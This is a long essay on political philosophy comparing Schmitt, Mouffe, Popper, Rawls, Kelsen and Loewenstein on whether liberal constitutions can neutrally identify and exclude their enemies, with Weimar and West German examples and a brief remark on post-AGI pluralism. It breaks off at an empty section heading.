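# Schmitt, Mouffe and the Liberal Exclusion of Enemies

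## How liberal orders justify excluding the intolerant

Liberal political orders let people live by very different religions, moralities and political creeds, but they restrict or exclude some groups on the ground that those groups would end this freedom for everyone else. Liberals usually defend such exclusion as impartial because anyone who follows the common rules may stay, whatever else they believe. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) and the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe (born 1943) dispute that defence. Both argue that somebody has to decide who counts as an enemy of the order, and that no neutral principle can determine the answer.

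Suppose a country's constitution protects its dozen religions. One of these is the faith of a growing movement whose members obey the law and win seats on local councils. The movement's published doctrine requires it, once it governs, to close every other house of worship and make leaving the faith a crime. Edmundson (2020), in *Tolerating the Conditionally Tolerant*, calls groups of roughly this kind "conditionally tolerant". The government can leave the movement alone and hope that it never wins, or ban it and so do to the movement something close to what the movement would do to others.

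Toleration, in the strict sense, requires both disapproval and power. Medina (2010), in *Militant Intolerant People*, describes it as forbearance towards people whose views one disagrees with and could suppress. Someone who does not care what the neighbours believe is indifferent rather than tolerant. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, adds that groups of equal power can have tolerant attitudes to each other, but that a question about using the law implies a stronger group that can use it. In the example, that group is the present majority, and the worry is that it may not stay the majority.

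Liberal neutrality goes beyond forbearance by requiring that the state not favour one view of the good life over another. Van de Wall (2023), in *The Dilemma Between Neutralization and Politicization*, traces its current form to a 1978 essay by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a government treats its citizens as equals only if it does not justify its policies by ranking their ways of life. A law can be neutral in its reasons, its application or its effects. A ban on loud noise after ten at night has a neutral reason, because everyone needs sleep, and a neutral application if the police enforce it against churches and nightclubs alike. It will still have unequal effects if one religion worships loudly at midnight. Liberals mostly promise neutral reasons and application, and few promise equal effects, since almost any law makes some lives harder to lead than others.

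Peter Balint, whose work Van de Wall discusses at length, treats neutrality as a "range concept", meaning that the state is neutral only among the ways of life within a permitted range. Van de Wall argues that setting the limits of that range takes a value judgement, and that this is exactly where a neutral state is open to Schmitt's criticism. A liberal can reply that the limits might rest on reasons anyone could accept. Karl Popper and John Rawls made the two most influential attempts to give such reasons.

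### Popper's paradox of tolerance

Popper, a philosopher of Jewish descent who left Vienna in 1937, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand. His remarks on the intolerant take up one paragraph of an endnote (chapter 7, note 4). He discusses the "paradox of tolerance" alongside a paradox of freedom (without any restraint, the bully is free to enslave the meek) and a paradox of democracy (a majority may vote for a tyrant). Unlimited tolerance, he writes, "must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", because the intolerant will destroy a tolerant society that does not defend itself. This is more a prediction than a logical contradiction, and it holds only where the intolerant are strong enough to win.

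Popper does not want the state to suppress every intolerant philosophy. As long as argument can answer such views and public opinion can keep them in check, he thinks suppression "would certainly be most unwise". But he claims the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because the intolerant may refuse to argue at all, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to answer arguments with "fists or pistols". He then goes further, saying that any movement that preaches intolerance places itself outside the law, and that the law should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder or kidnapping. These two standards conflict when a movement preaches intolerance but is willing to debate, because only the second would outlaw it.

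Readers have disputed how much intolerance Popper would tolerate ever since his paragraph on the subject became a popular cartoon. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* argues that people across the political spectrum have misrepresented him as an advocate of censorship. Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* concludes from his letters and later lectures that he drew the line at violence, direct incitement to it, or a credible threat of it. His later work offers good evidence for this. In a 1981 essay he wrote that intolerant groups may freely publish their theories as rational proposals, and that the duty to tolerate a minority ends when it begins to act violently. In a 1963 lecture in Delhi he told of a jungle community that held all life sacred, including the lives of tigers, and died out because the tigers did not reciprocate.

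The reading fits the original note less well, because Popper lists incitement to intolerance and persecution there as an offence in its own right and uses murder and kidnapping only as comparisons. The 1981 essay also bears directly on the movement in the example. Popper says that "we must not submit" to a party that conspires to abolish democracy, even if it has gained a majority. Open Inquiry attributes this to his fear that violence would follow, which is probably right. Even so, Popper would resist such a party as soon as it won an election, possibly before it had hurt anyone.

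All these statements rest on the idea of reciprocity. Popper ends the note by asking for a government that "tolerates all who are prepared to reciprocate" and that answers to the public. The reciprocity rule appeals to liberals because it depends only on how a group treats other groups, not on its creed. But deciding whether a peaceful movement is "prepared" to reciprocate requires forecasting what it would do with power it does not yet have, and Popper says little about who should make the forecast or how sure they must be.

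### Rawls's two accounts

John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher whose work set the terms of the later liberal debate, specified how sure liberal orders must be before they exclude the intolerant. He discusses the problem in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), "Toleration of the Intolerant". The first of his two principles of justice guarantees everyone equal basic liberties, and he counts a sect as intolerant if it rejects this principle.

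Rawls begins, as SuperSummary's study guide to *A Theory of Justice* notes, by asking whether an intolerant sect has any right to complain when others do not tolerate it. He thinks it does not, because a complaint has force only when it appeals to a principle that the person complaining also accepts, and the sect would deny others the liberty it claims for itself. Popper came close to stopping at this point when he said in the Delhi lecture that the tolerant have no obligation to tolerate those who do not reciprocate. Rawls goes on to argue that the sect's lack of a valid complaint gives nobody else a right to suppress it, because the tolerant citizens are still bound by their own principle, which covers the sect's members too. In a sentence that Medina quotes, Rawls says the sect's freedom may be limited "only when the tolerant sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and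 the institution of liberty are in danger.

The test requires that the belief be sincere and that there be reason for it. In his general discussion of liberty of conscience, just before section 35, Rawls asks for forms of argument that people generally accept and for "a reasonably certain interference with the essentials of public order". Dislike of the movement would not meet that standard, nor would vague alarm at its council seats. Good evidence that it was about to take control of the courts and the police might. The danger must come from what the group can do as well as what it believes, which is a stricter rule than the one in the closing sentences of Popper's note.

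Rawls also thought that life under free institutions would tend to wear away a sect's intolerance, unless the sect was strong enough to impose its will at once. Medina calls this empirically dubious, since a group stuck on the fringe may grow more radical. He points to the Weimar Republic (the German democracy that fell to Hitler in 1933) and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremist parties used free speech and free elections against the constitution. These cases undercut Rawls's optimism, but they are weaker evidence that earlier suppression would have saved either republic. Medina himself grants that neither country had a long constitutional tradition, while the United States remained a democracy through a civil war and two world wars.

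*Political Liberalism* (1993) takes a different approach. Rawls had come to believe that free institutions naturally produce lasting disagreement about religion, philosophy and morals, so a just society could not depend on everyone sharing one moral outlook. He looked instead for political principles that people with conflicting doctrines could each endorse for their own reasons. He therefore had to specify whose endorsement counts, and he chose that of "reasonable" people.

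Rawls defines reasonable people as those who are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation among free and equal citizens and to keep to them, provided that others do the same. A reasonable doctrine accepts constitutional democracy and "its companion idea of legitimate law", as he puts it in a 1997 essay reprinted in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005). Calling people unreasonable in this sense does not question their intelligence, and a doctrine need not itself be liberal to be reasonable. In a 1998 letter to his editor, Rawls counted Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, among the faiths that can support a constitutional democracy, but he excluded fundamentalism.

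Rawls wrote that unreasonable doctrines, those that reject democratic freedoms, seem to be a permanent fact of life, and that citizens have the practical task of containing them "like war and disease". Van de Wall uses this line as the epigraph to his first chapter. Rawls permits much milder measures than the bans this harsh simile might suggest, because he separates a group's liberties from its say in what counts as a fair constitution.

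Rawls is more generous than Popper in protecting liberties. In the 1997 essay, he says that how far a society tolerates unreasonable doctrines depends on the principles of justice and the kinds of actions they permit. According to Medina, he would protect even open advocacy of revolution until a constitutional crisis, in which free institutions can no longer work or take steps to preserve themselves. American law already protects much of this speech, since the Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that a state may punish advocacy only if it is intended to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Rawls would also require a constitutional crisis, and Medina objects that this leaves militants free to prepare the crisis in the meantime. The objection is fair, but it concerns when the state may act and doesn't address Rawls's reasons for restraint.

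Rawls is much stricter about justification. He writes that some people see politics as a relation of "friend or foe", or as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth, and that "political liberalism does not engage those who think this way." Members of the movement in the example would keep their votes, pulpits and council seats, but their objections to the constitution would carry no weight in deciding whether it is legitimate. Mouffe's attack on Rawls starts from the fact that liberal citizens write the definition that their opponents fail to meet.

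### Schmitt and Mouffe

"Friend or foe" is very nearly Schmitt's own formula. He taught constitutional law in Bonn and Berlin under the Weimar Republic, when he wrote the books that matter most here: *Political Theology* (1922), on sovereignty, and *The Concept of the Political* (1927), on enemies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he had not supported the Nazis before Hitler came to power. He joined the party in 1933 and quickly became known as its "Crown Jurist". In 1934 he publicly defended Hitler's killing of political opponents in the "Night of the Long Knives". Popper later named that night among the events that made him give up absolute non-violence and accept that toleration has a limit.

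Schmitt also worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. In 1936, rivals who thought him a turncoat pushed him out of his leading position. He then turned to international law, apparently at first to justify German expansion. After the war the Allies detained and interrogated him but did not put him on trial. He never held an academic post again, and he remained, in the encyclopedia's words, "obstinately unrepentant".

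Schmitt's Nazi record affects how his work should be read. Scholars disagree about whether he joined the party out of ambition or because his ideas already leaned that way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a strong case for the latter in his anti-liberal jurisprudence and his antisemitism. The same entry finds that his declared aim of defending the Weimar constitution is at times barely distinguishable from a call for a more authoritarian one. So when Schmitt writes that every political community distinguishes friends from enemies, readers have to ask whether he is describing politics or recommending a kind of politics, and watch for places where he shifts from one to the other. His record also shows a risk in using his theory, since a jurist who believes that all law rests on a sovereign's decision has very little basis for objecting when the sovereign decides on murder.

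Whether Schmitt's arguments are sound does not depend on who made them. If Schmitt says that no constitution can identify its own enemies by rule, a liberal who wants to reject that claim has to find the mistake in it. Accepting part of his argument also does not commit anyone to his politics, as Mouffe's career shows.

Mouffe is a left-wing theorist who taught for many years at the University of Westminster in London. With the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau she wrote *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which tried to build a socialist politics out of many democratic struggles, including feminist and anti-racist ones, instead of the working class alone. In the 1990s she took up Schmitt as an opponent worth learning from, and she edited the collection *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt* (1999). She agrees with him that politics always involves a line between "us" and "them", but rejects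 his conclusion that a liberal democracy cannot survive deep division among its citizens. She wants to use his criticism to strengthen liberal democracy.

The same question now comes up in plans for a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some of these plans include a pluralist framework, in which many communities with different values live side by side under a few common rules. Such a framework has to keep out communities that would conquer the rest, so somebody must decide which communities those are, and whoever controls AGI may be able to enforce that decision for a very long time.

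## Schmitt's friend and enemy, and the sovereign who decides

Schmitt gives two arguments that no neutral rule can determine whom a political order should exclude. In *The Concept of the Political* (2007), he starts from what an enemy is and concludes that outsiders cannot judge who is an enemy of whom. In *Political Theology* (1985), he argues that because lawmakers can foresee only so much, somebody has to decide without the law's help in a grave enough crisis. The dates are those of the English editions, and the 2007 edition translates the text Schmitt revised in 1932.

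### What makes an enemy

Schmitt observes that other areas of life each have a basic pair of opposites: good and evil in morality, beautiful and ugly in art, profitable and unprofitable in economics. He proposes friend and enemy as the pair for politics. He means this as a criterion for recognising political conflict, and he says it is not an exhaustive definition.

Unlike art and economics, politics has no subject matter of its own, in Schmitt's view. "Friend" and "enemy" mark "the utmost degree of intensity" with which groups of people unite or separate, whatever the issue. A quarrel about the sacraments or the price of grain becomes political when it is strong enough to sort people into groups that would fight each other. Schmitt argues that the needs of the fight then take priority over the original subject. Two churches at war need allies and supplies, so their leaders may sign treaties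 with governments whose theology they detest.

Schmitt uses "fighting" to mean killing, and he ties the word "enemy" to "the real possibility of physical killing". He rules out figurative uses, such as competition between firms, argument between scholars, or the sense in which everybody's life is a struggle. A relation is political because both sides know it could come to war and act accordingly, even if war never comes. Schmitt says that war is neither the aim nor the content of politics, that avoiding it may be the sensible policy, and that a state can stay neutral in other states' quarrels.

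For Schmitt, a political enemy is always a group. Latin has *inimicus* for a person who hates you and *hostis* for a people at war with yours, and Greek has a similar pair, whereas German has only *Feind*. The Latin text of "Love your enemies" uses *inimicos*, so Schmitt takes it as advice about private life. He adds that in a thousand years of war with Muslims, it never occurred to a Christian to surrender Europe out of love for the Saracens or Turks. This is better evidence of how Christians behaved than of what the verse means. On his account, a soldier need not hate the person he shoots at, and a private person, as such, has no political enemies.

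An enemy need not be wicked, ugly or a business rival, and trading with him may be profitable. Schmitt says it is enough that he is, in an especially intense way, "existentially something different and alien", so that conflict is possible in the extreme case. People at war usually do come to think their enemies evil and ugly, and Schmitt thinks this is because strong hostility draws support from every other distinction people make. But he denies that being evil or ugly makes someone an enemy, since a people may think its neighbours' morals appalling and have no quarrel with them. If this is right, the majority in the earlier example could treat the militant religious movement as an enemy without finding its members wicked, and a moral case against the members would not by itself make them enemies.

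The criterion settles some cases that look hard. A trade union that strikes for higher wages is not political in Schmitt's sense, however angry its members are. It becomes political if they come to see employers as a class they are prepared to fight, in a civil war or through a state they have captured. A church can urge a believer to accept martyrdom for the good of his own soul without being political, but it becomes political once its leaders ask him to die for the church as an earthly power or proclaim a crusade. Schmitt adds that a church or union would also be political if it could effectively forbid its members to fight in the state's wars, because it would then be denying that the state's enemy is an enemy.

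Schmitt was arguing against the English political theorists Harold Laski and G. D. H. Cole, who held that the state is one association among many, alongside churches, unions, families and clubs, and that none of them has a standing first claim on a person's loyalty. Laski often cited Bismarck, the German chancellor, who attacked both the Catholic Church and the socialists and failed both times. Schmitt accepts this history but thinks it clear that neither group could have stopped Bismarck from fighting a war. He quotes a letter in which the English cardinal John Henry Newman imagines England sending warships against the Pope and his allies. Newman wrote that English Catholics would use every constitutional means to prevent it, but once the war began they would do no more than pray and work for its end. This answers Laski about wartime. In peacetime, though, a government that would win any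 final confrontation may still lose every strike, and Schmitt concedes that economic interests can be stronger than anything the government wants.

Pacifists look like a counterexample. Schmitt replies that if they hated war enough to go to war against everyone who did not, they too would have divided people into friends and enemies. That is true of pacifists who fight, but it leaves out those who refuse to. Schmitt predicts that if a whole people disarms and declares its friendship for the world, another people will take over its protection and decide who the enemy is. Protectorates under international law are a real instance of this. But the prediction depends on there being armed and ambitious neighbours, and nothing in the definition of the political guarantees that.

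Peaceful rivalry is a harder case for Schmitt. Two parties may alternate in office for a century, spend fortunes attacking each other and never think of taking up arms. Most people would give this as their first example of politics, but it hardly qualifies by Schmitt's criterion. He answers that such contests are political in a secondary sense, because they are protected by an earlier decision about who is friend and who is enemy. George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, quotes in his introduction a remark by Lord Balfour that fits this answer: British politics presupposes "a people so fundamentally at one that they can safely afford to bicker". But the remark supports only part of Schmitt's answer. Peaceful rivals may well need some prior unity, but long habit or shared institutions could supply it without an enemy to unite against.

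### Why only the participants can judge

Schmitt says that neither a pre-existing general rule nor a disinterested third party can settle a conflict between enemies. Only the participants can judge whether the other side "intends to negate his opponent's way of life" and whether they must therefore fight. He gives little argument for this where he asserts it, so readers have to put one together.

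Schmitt holds that a group that believes its existence is under threat must judge the threat for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a collective version of the logic of self-defence. Someone facing a man with a knife cannot let a committee decide whether he is in danger. It helps Schmitt's argument that a way of life is harder to define than a body. A foreign arbitrator could count the tanks on a border, but could not easily say whether a small people that lost its language would still be the same people, since that depends on what its members care about.

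Schmitt also thinks the authority to name a group's enemies matters because whoever holds it can send the group's members to kill and die. A people that leaves this decision to others is, he says, "no longer a politically free people". He therefore distrusts the demand that states fight only for a just cause. If it means that they should fight only real enemies, he thinks it is obvious. Otherwise, he suspects that someone else wants to choose their enemies for them. He brings up the Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy but kept the right of self-defence. Each government would judge whether it was defending itself, so they had condemned aggressive war without agreeing on who would decide which side was the aggressor.

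The comparison with self-defence is weaker than it looks. A person who loses a fight to the death dies, but a political community can perish while all its members live on, as the encyclopedia's entry points out. What counts as its survival depends partly on where its members draw the line between themselves and outsiders, so in identifying a threat they also help define what is threatened. Besides, the law does let outsiders judge self-defence. The man facing the knife has to decide on the spot, but a jury may later decide that he had no good reason to be afraid.

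Schmitt's best answer to the point about juries is that no jury sits above states, and that if one did and could enforce its verdicts, it would itself be the body that decides who the enemy is. This is a good reason to think that outsiders often cannot bind the parties, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a neutral judge. But it is no reason to think that outsiders cannot know who attacked whom, and historians often do know. Schmitt therefore hasn't shown that it is pointless to ask whether a group was really an aggressor.

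Citizens within each group also disagree about who threatens them, most of all when the supposed enemy lives among them. Schmitt notes that every state has some formula for declaring an internal enemy, and cites the public declarations of the Greek republics and of Rome, along with ostracism, expulsion and outlawry. *Political Theology* is about who gets to use that formula.

### When the law runs out

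The book begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Earlier writers had defined sovereignty as the highest power in a state. Schmitt thinks it matters little whether one accepts that definition, because people usually quarrel over who decides, in an actual conflict, what public safety requires, and seldom over the abstract concept.

Schmitt's argument begins with ordinary law. A legal rule describes a type of situation and attaches consequences to it, so it works only where events are regular enough to fit the description. "Every norm presupposes a normal situation", he writes in *The Concept of the Political*. For example, a rule that the police must bring anyone they arrest before a judge within two days presupposes that the courts are open, that judges can reach them and that the police obey orders. In a civil war, continuing to apply the rule would produce haphazard results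 and might delay the return of peace.

Lawmakers cannot write a rule for every such breakdown, because they cannot know in advance what form it will take or what ending it will require. They may write "invasion" and "insurrection" into an emergency clause and then face a banking collapse. On Schmitt's view, a constitution can at most name who may act. That person or body decides whether there is an extreme emergency, does what seems necessary to end it, suspending the law if need be, and decides when things are back to normal. For Schmitt, whoever can do this is sovereign.

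Schmitt finds the idea in the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who asked whether a prince's promises to the estates (the assemblies that represented the orders of society) bind him. Bodin answered that they do, except in urgent necessity. If the prince needed the estates' consent even then, he would have to let them dispense with him, and prince and people would take turns ruling, which Bodin thought absurd.

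A liberal might accept a sovereign who simply responds to emergencies, but people in conflict disagree about what is normal. Schmitt remarks that when a state divides, every party wants the general good, and that what counts as public order depends on whether a militaristic bureaucracy or someone else is judging. A sovereign who restores normality therefore restores some group's idea of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he will have to side with one group against another, and will probably suppress the losers by force.

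In the example, the present majority thinks it normal for a country to have a dozen religions, and the movement thinks it normal to have one. An emergency decree to protect "public order" would protect the majority's idea of order and treat the movement as an enemy. For Schmitt, the government could not avoid taking a political side by calling the matter purely religious or legal. In the preface to the 1934 edition, he writes that deciding something is unpolitical is always political, whoever decides it and for whatever reasons.

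Schmitt's argument can be tested on Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which allowed the president to take the necessary measures when public order was in serious danger, and listed seven articles on basic rights that he could suspend. Schwab reports that most constitutional lawyers read the list as the limit of what the president could set aside. Schmitt thought it limited only the suspension of basic rights and left the president free to take other measures, since the drafters could not have foreseen what a crisis would demand. The dispute supports both sides a little. The wording had not settled how far the power went, as Schmitt would expect, but lawyers still argued about it as a question of law, and most of them thought the law set a limit.

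Lawmakers can also do more than Schmitt allows. Besides rules about conduct, legal systems contain rules of competence, which assign the power to decide. A constitution can give a court the final say on interpretation, require two-thirds of parliament to declare an emergency, and set a date when the emergency ends. Those who decide can be wrong and their decisions still binding, but they don't stand above the law, because they hold limited offices under it.

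Schmitt replies that rules of competence are rules too, and need normal conditions like the rest. Parliament cannot vote if armed men have closed the building, and if two people each claim to have won the presidency, a clause that gives powers to "the president" is no help. He adds, following Hobbes, that the sovereignty of law means only the sovereignty of the people who draw it up and administer it. He is right about collapse, since no set of rules can guarantee the conditions under which people will follow it. Most emergencies fall well short of collapse, though, and he claims too much about those. He argues that the decision cannot be "entirely derived" from a norm, and a page later concludes that the power to act must "necessarily be unlimited". But a rule that does not fully determine a decision may still forbid most of what an official in a crisis would like to do.

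Some states seem to have no sovereign. In many Western democracies, according to the encyclopedia's entry, probably nobody could successfully suspend the whole of the law. Soldiers, judges and voters would not go along with it. These states may be badly prepared for a disaster, but it would be odd to say that they have no legal order.

One answer on Schmitt's behalf is that people can find the sovereign if they look. In a 2005 foreword to *Political Theology*, the political theorist Tracy Strong pointed out that the United States had enough emergency powers in law, with no expiry date, to let its executive rule the whole country freely. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a president with these powers on paper might still be unable to set all law aside in practice.

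Schmitt himself had a subtler answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from his earlier study of dictatorship. The governments of the French Revolution ruled by force and disregarded the old law, but claimed to do so in the name of the French people, to make a new constitution possible. On this model, the sovereign in a democracy is the people when they found a constitution, and no official needs to hold that power afterwards.

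The claim that every legal order rests on a sovereign's decision then becomes hard to check, because the decision may have been made centuries ago. According to the same entry, Schmitt must be making a claim about legitimacy. Where no sovereign secures a shared normality, people can no longer predict what the law will require of them, and the law loses its claim to their obedience even if officials go on applying it. This reading saves the theory by changing it, and Schmitt would still have to explain why predictable law needs anyone with the power to suspend all of it. The settled democracies that seem to lack such a person have, on the whole, had more predictable law than the Weimar Republic had under article 48.

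### Strauss's question: description or recommendation

In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt insists that he is describing how things are. He says the division into friends and enemies exists whether people welcome it or think it a relic of barbarism. The German political philosopher Leo Strauss disagrees in his 1932 review, *Notes on Carl Schmitt, The Concept of the Political*, which the English edition reprints. He argues that Schmitt does not, and could not, limit himself to description.

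Strauss begins with statements by Schmitt that are in tension. Schmitt treats the political as inescapable because anyone who tries to abolish it has to fight and so falls back into it. But he also grants that a completely pacified world is conceivable, and that he does not know whether or when it will come. He even admits that the belief that human beings are dangerous, which he finds in all genuine political theories, is a kind of profession of faith. So the political is inescapable only while some such conflict remains possible. Schmitt evidently minds the prospect of its ending, though someone who merely recorded its existence would have no reason to.

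Military prudence cannot explain why Schmitt defends the political, because no nation at war wants its enemies to be dangerous. Strauss recalls the Roman Fabricius, who heard that a Greek philosopher had declared pleasure the greatest good and wished that Rome's enemies would believe it for as long as the war lasted. Strauss finds a better explanation in Schmitt's list of what would remain in a world without enemies: culture, civilization, economics, morality, law, art, entertainment and so on. He takes "entertainment" to be the item that matters, and reads Schmitt as disgusted by a life in which nothing is serious any more. He concludes that Schmitt's defence of the political is at bottom a moral position. Relying so heavily on one word is risky, but Strauss had other evidence. Schmitt does not sound neutral when he calls it "sinister and crazy" to ask people to kill and die so that trade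 and industry may flourish.

Being told that he holds a moral position embarrasses Schmitt because he accuses liberals of passing off political choices as morality. Strauss adds that Schmitt relies on premises he shares with liberals. When Schmitt calls human beings evil, he means that they are dangerous in the way animals are, through hunger, fear and jealousy, and he takes this picture from Hobbes and other seventeenth-century philosophers. Hobbes used it to persuade people to leave the state of nature, life without a common power over them. He based each person's right to preserve his own life on it, and in Strauss's view that right made him the founder of liberalism. According to Hobbes, a soldier who runs from battle out of fear acts dishonourably but not unjustly. Schmitt wants a state that can demand readiness to die, but Hobbes's picture of human nature gives him no basis for that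 demand.

Strauss also thinks that Schmitt conceals his own moral commitment and so lets liberals reserve the word "morality" for their humanitarian kind, which leaves him "trapped in the view that he is attacking". He compares Schmitt's attitude with liberal tolerance, because someone who values the political for its own sake ends up respecting every group that is serious enough to fight, whatever its cause, much as a liberal respects every creed whose followers keep the peace.

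Schmitt's strongest reply would replace the claim that nobody can ever escape the political with a more modest one. As long as any group is prepared to fight, people who refuse to tell friends from enemies will not abolish enmity. They will fall into disorder or come under the rule of people who do make the distinction, and in either case they will lose the protection that, for Schmitt as for Hobbes, a state owes its members in return for obedience. One can accept this without admiring danger, and Strauss himself allows that the political is inescapable in this conditional sense. Schmitt can add that even in a pacified world somebody would control the worldwide economic and technical organisation, and he asks who would hold that "frightening power".

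None of this is a reason to want enmity to last. For that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmitt relies on the claim that life without enmity would be shallow, devoted to consumption and amusement, with no cause that required anything of anyone. Some interpreters find a theological reason underneath. If human beings are dangerous because of original sin, only God can end enmity, and liberals who hope to end it themselves are guilty of pride. Schmitt would probably answer that the liberal hope for a peaceful humanity is also an article of faith, and perhaps it is. But even if people need a cause larger than their own contentment, it does not follow that killing and dying for a political community provides one, let alone that nothing else could. Many people have found such a cause in medicine, or in a religion that forbids them to fight. A liberal can reject Schmitt's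 case for enmity and still accept the modest reply. In the country of the example, he would then have to say who should judge whether a movement whose members have so far obeyed the law is a group prepared to fight.

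## Whether a neutral constitution can name its enemies

In *Legality and Legitimacy*, Schmitt dealt with the enemy who seeks power by legal means. He finished the book in July 1932. Three weeks later the Nazis and the Communists together won more than half the seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament. Both parties wanted to replace the constitution and were using its elections to gain the power to do so.

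### The equal chance

Schmitt argues that in a parliamentary state, a law binds people because a majority passed it by the correct procedure, whatever it contains. He thinks the losers have good reason to accept this only if they have an equal chance of becoming the majority and changing the law. Without that chance, 51 percent of the voters would be ruling the other 49 percent. So even a state that claims to be neutral about everything else has to uphold the principle of equal chance.

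A neutral constitution has difficulty with a party that means to abolish political competition once it has won. If the state gives that party the same chance as the others, the party may take office lawfully, outlaw its rivals and, in Schmitt's image, shut the door of legality behind it. If the state refuses, it gives up the equal chance, and the people in office judge which of their own rivals deserve to compete.

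Schmitt thinks that people in office have an advantage even before they outlaw anyone, which he calls a premium on the lawful possession of power. They interpret vague legal terms such as "public security" and "danger". Their acts are also presumed legal, and people must obey their orders at once even if a court may later overturn them. If an interior minister bans an opposition rally a week before an election, a court may overturn the ban a month after the vote, too late to help the party. The premium matters little while the parties trust each other to leave office. Once they stop, each has a reason to close the legal route to power before the others can, and the outcome depends on who is in office at that moment.

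The dilemma is strongest if the state owes every party an equal chance without conditions. Popper and Rawls would deny that it does. On their view, a state can without contradiction limit that chance to parties that would keep it open for others, much as a club can expel members who try to lock the rest out. But such a state is no longer neutral between parties, and someone still has to judge what a party would do in office.

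Article 76 of the Weimar constitution let the Reichstag amend it if two-thirds of the members were present and two-thirds of those present agreed. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the standard commentary, held that such a majority could change anything in the constitution. On that reading, it could lawfully abolish elections and Article 76 itself. Schmitt described this as neutrality to the point of suicide.

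Schmitt also denied that a bigger majority made such a change more legitimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought majority rule acceptable only among people who share a political identity, since they agree on the fundamentals and losing a vote does not put them under foreign rule. Where people do not agree on the fundamentals, two-thirds can oppress a third just as half can oppress the other half. He concluded that no amendment could change the basic choices of 1919, such as democracy, the republic and the rule of law, and that only the people could do so, by founding a new order.

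Events soon bore out Schmitt's worry about Article 76. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The government had made full use of its premium, the advantage that comes from legally holding power. The police had arrested the 81 Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, Hermann Göring, who presided, left their seats out of the count, and storm troopers stood in the building. Yet 444 votes would have been more than two-thirds of the full house of 647 even if every missing deputy had voted no. Fear probably won some of those votes, but the two-thirds rule did not stop a determined majority.

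Schmitt's remedy, which was to make the president rather than a constitutional court the guardian of the constitution, was worse than his diagnosis. He also read the president's emergency powers very broadly. In July 1932 the president used them to remove the government of Prussia, the largest German state, where parties loyal to the republic still held office. He had turned a power meant to protect the constitution on some of its strongest supporters. When Schmitt defended the measure in court that autumn, he was arguing for the office that held most of the advantages he had explained.

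### Kelsen and Loewenstein

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who had helped to draft Austria's constitution of 1920, would have admitted the hostile party. His short essay *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy", 1932) argues that a democracy that maintains itself by force against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. Kelsen wrote that its friends should stay true to their flag even as the ship sinks, and hope that the ideal of freedom will one day return. He acknowledged that democracy defends itself less against its opponents than any other form of government does, and he thought this its misfortune.

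Kelsen's argument has a gap when read against his own theory of democracy. He held that majority rule presupposes a minority that can become the majority. A vote to end all elections removes that possibility for everyone who comes later, so it is hard to defend as just another exercise of majority rule. Kelsen could answer that although the vote may be wrong, nobody has the authority to overrule it. In practice, generals or a president would overrule it, and no one could make them hand power back. The removal of the Prussian government gives this answer some weight.

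Even so, Kelsen's essay supports less than it seems to, because banning a party with 5% of the vote is not ruling against the people, even if it is wrong for other reasons. After the war, Kelsen accepted that a democratic government may use force against attempts to overthrow it by force, which puts him close to the later Popper. On that view, the state can act against a hostile party's armed wing but must leave its candidates alone.

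Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who left for the United States after the Nazis took power, drew the opposite lesson. His two-part 1937 article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*, describes fascism as a technique for winning power, with no serious ideas behind it. He argued that better arguments will not stop fascists, because they stir up emotion and use the freedoms of democracy to get inside it. He reviewed European laws against political uniforms, private armies, incitement and subversive parties, and urged democracies to go further, even if that meant violating their own principles for a time. The article introduced the term militant democracy, which now means a democracy that legally restricts groups seeking to abolish it.

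Loewenstein says much less about who should use these powers, beyond trusting them to "liberal-minded men". Weimar shows why that is not enough. The republic already had laws against its enemies. In April 1932 the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, banned the SA, the Nazi party's private army, but his successor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban in June. Repressive laws protect a democracy only while the people in charge of them want it to survive, and are dangerous under anyone else.

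### What the Basic Law puts out of reach

The Basic Law, West Germany's constitution of 1949, contains both parts of Schmitt's dilemma but favors limits on amendment. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that touch the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal structure, so no majority can lawfully do what the Reichstag did in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schmitt's argument for such limits has been very influential in postwar constitutional thought, in Germany and elsewhere. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt another constitution, which is roughly the one exit Schmitt allowed.

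Under Article 21(2), a party is unconstitutional if, by its aims or the behaviour of its supporters, it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the existence of the state. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Der Antrag der Bundesregierung beim Bundesverfassungsgericht auf Verbot der KPD*, the drafters based this procedure on the lessons of Weimar.

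According to Humanistische Union's *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, only the Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) or the federal government may apply to ban a party, and only the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) may impose the ban. Eight judges hear the case, and six must agree to a ban. There is no appeal within Germany, though a banned party can complain to the European human rights institutions in Strasbourg. Other associations have less protection, because an interior minister can ban them and they must go to court afterwards.

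### The party cases

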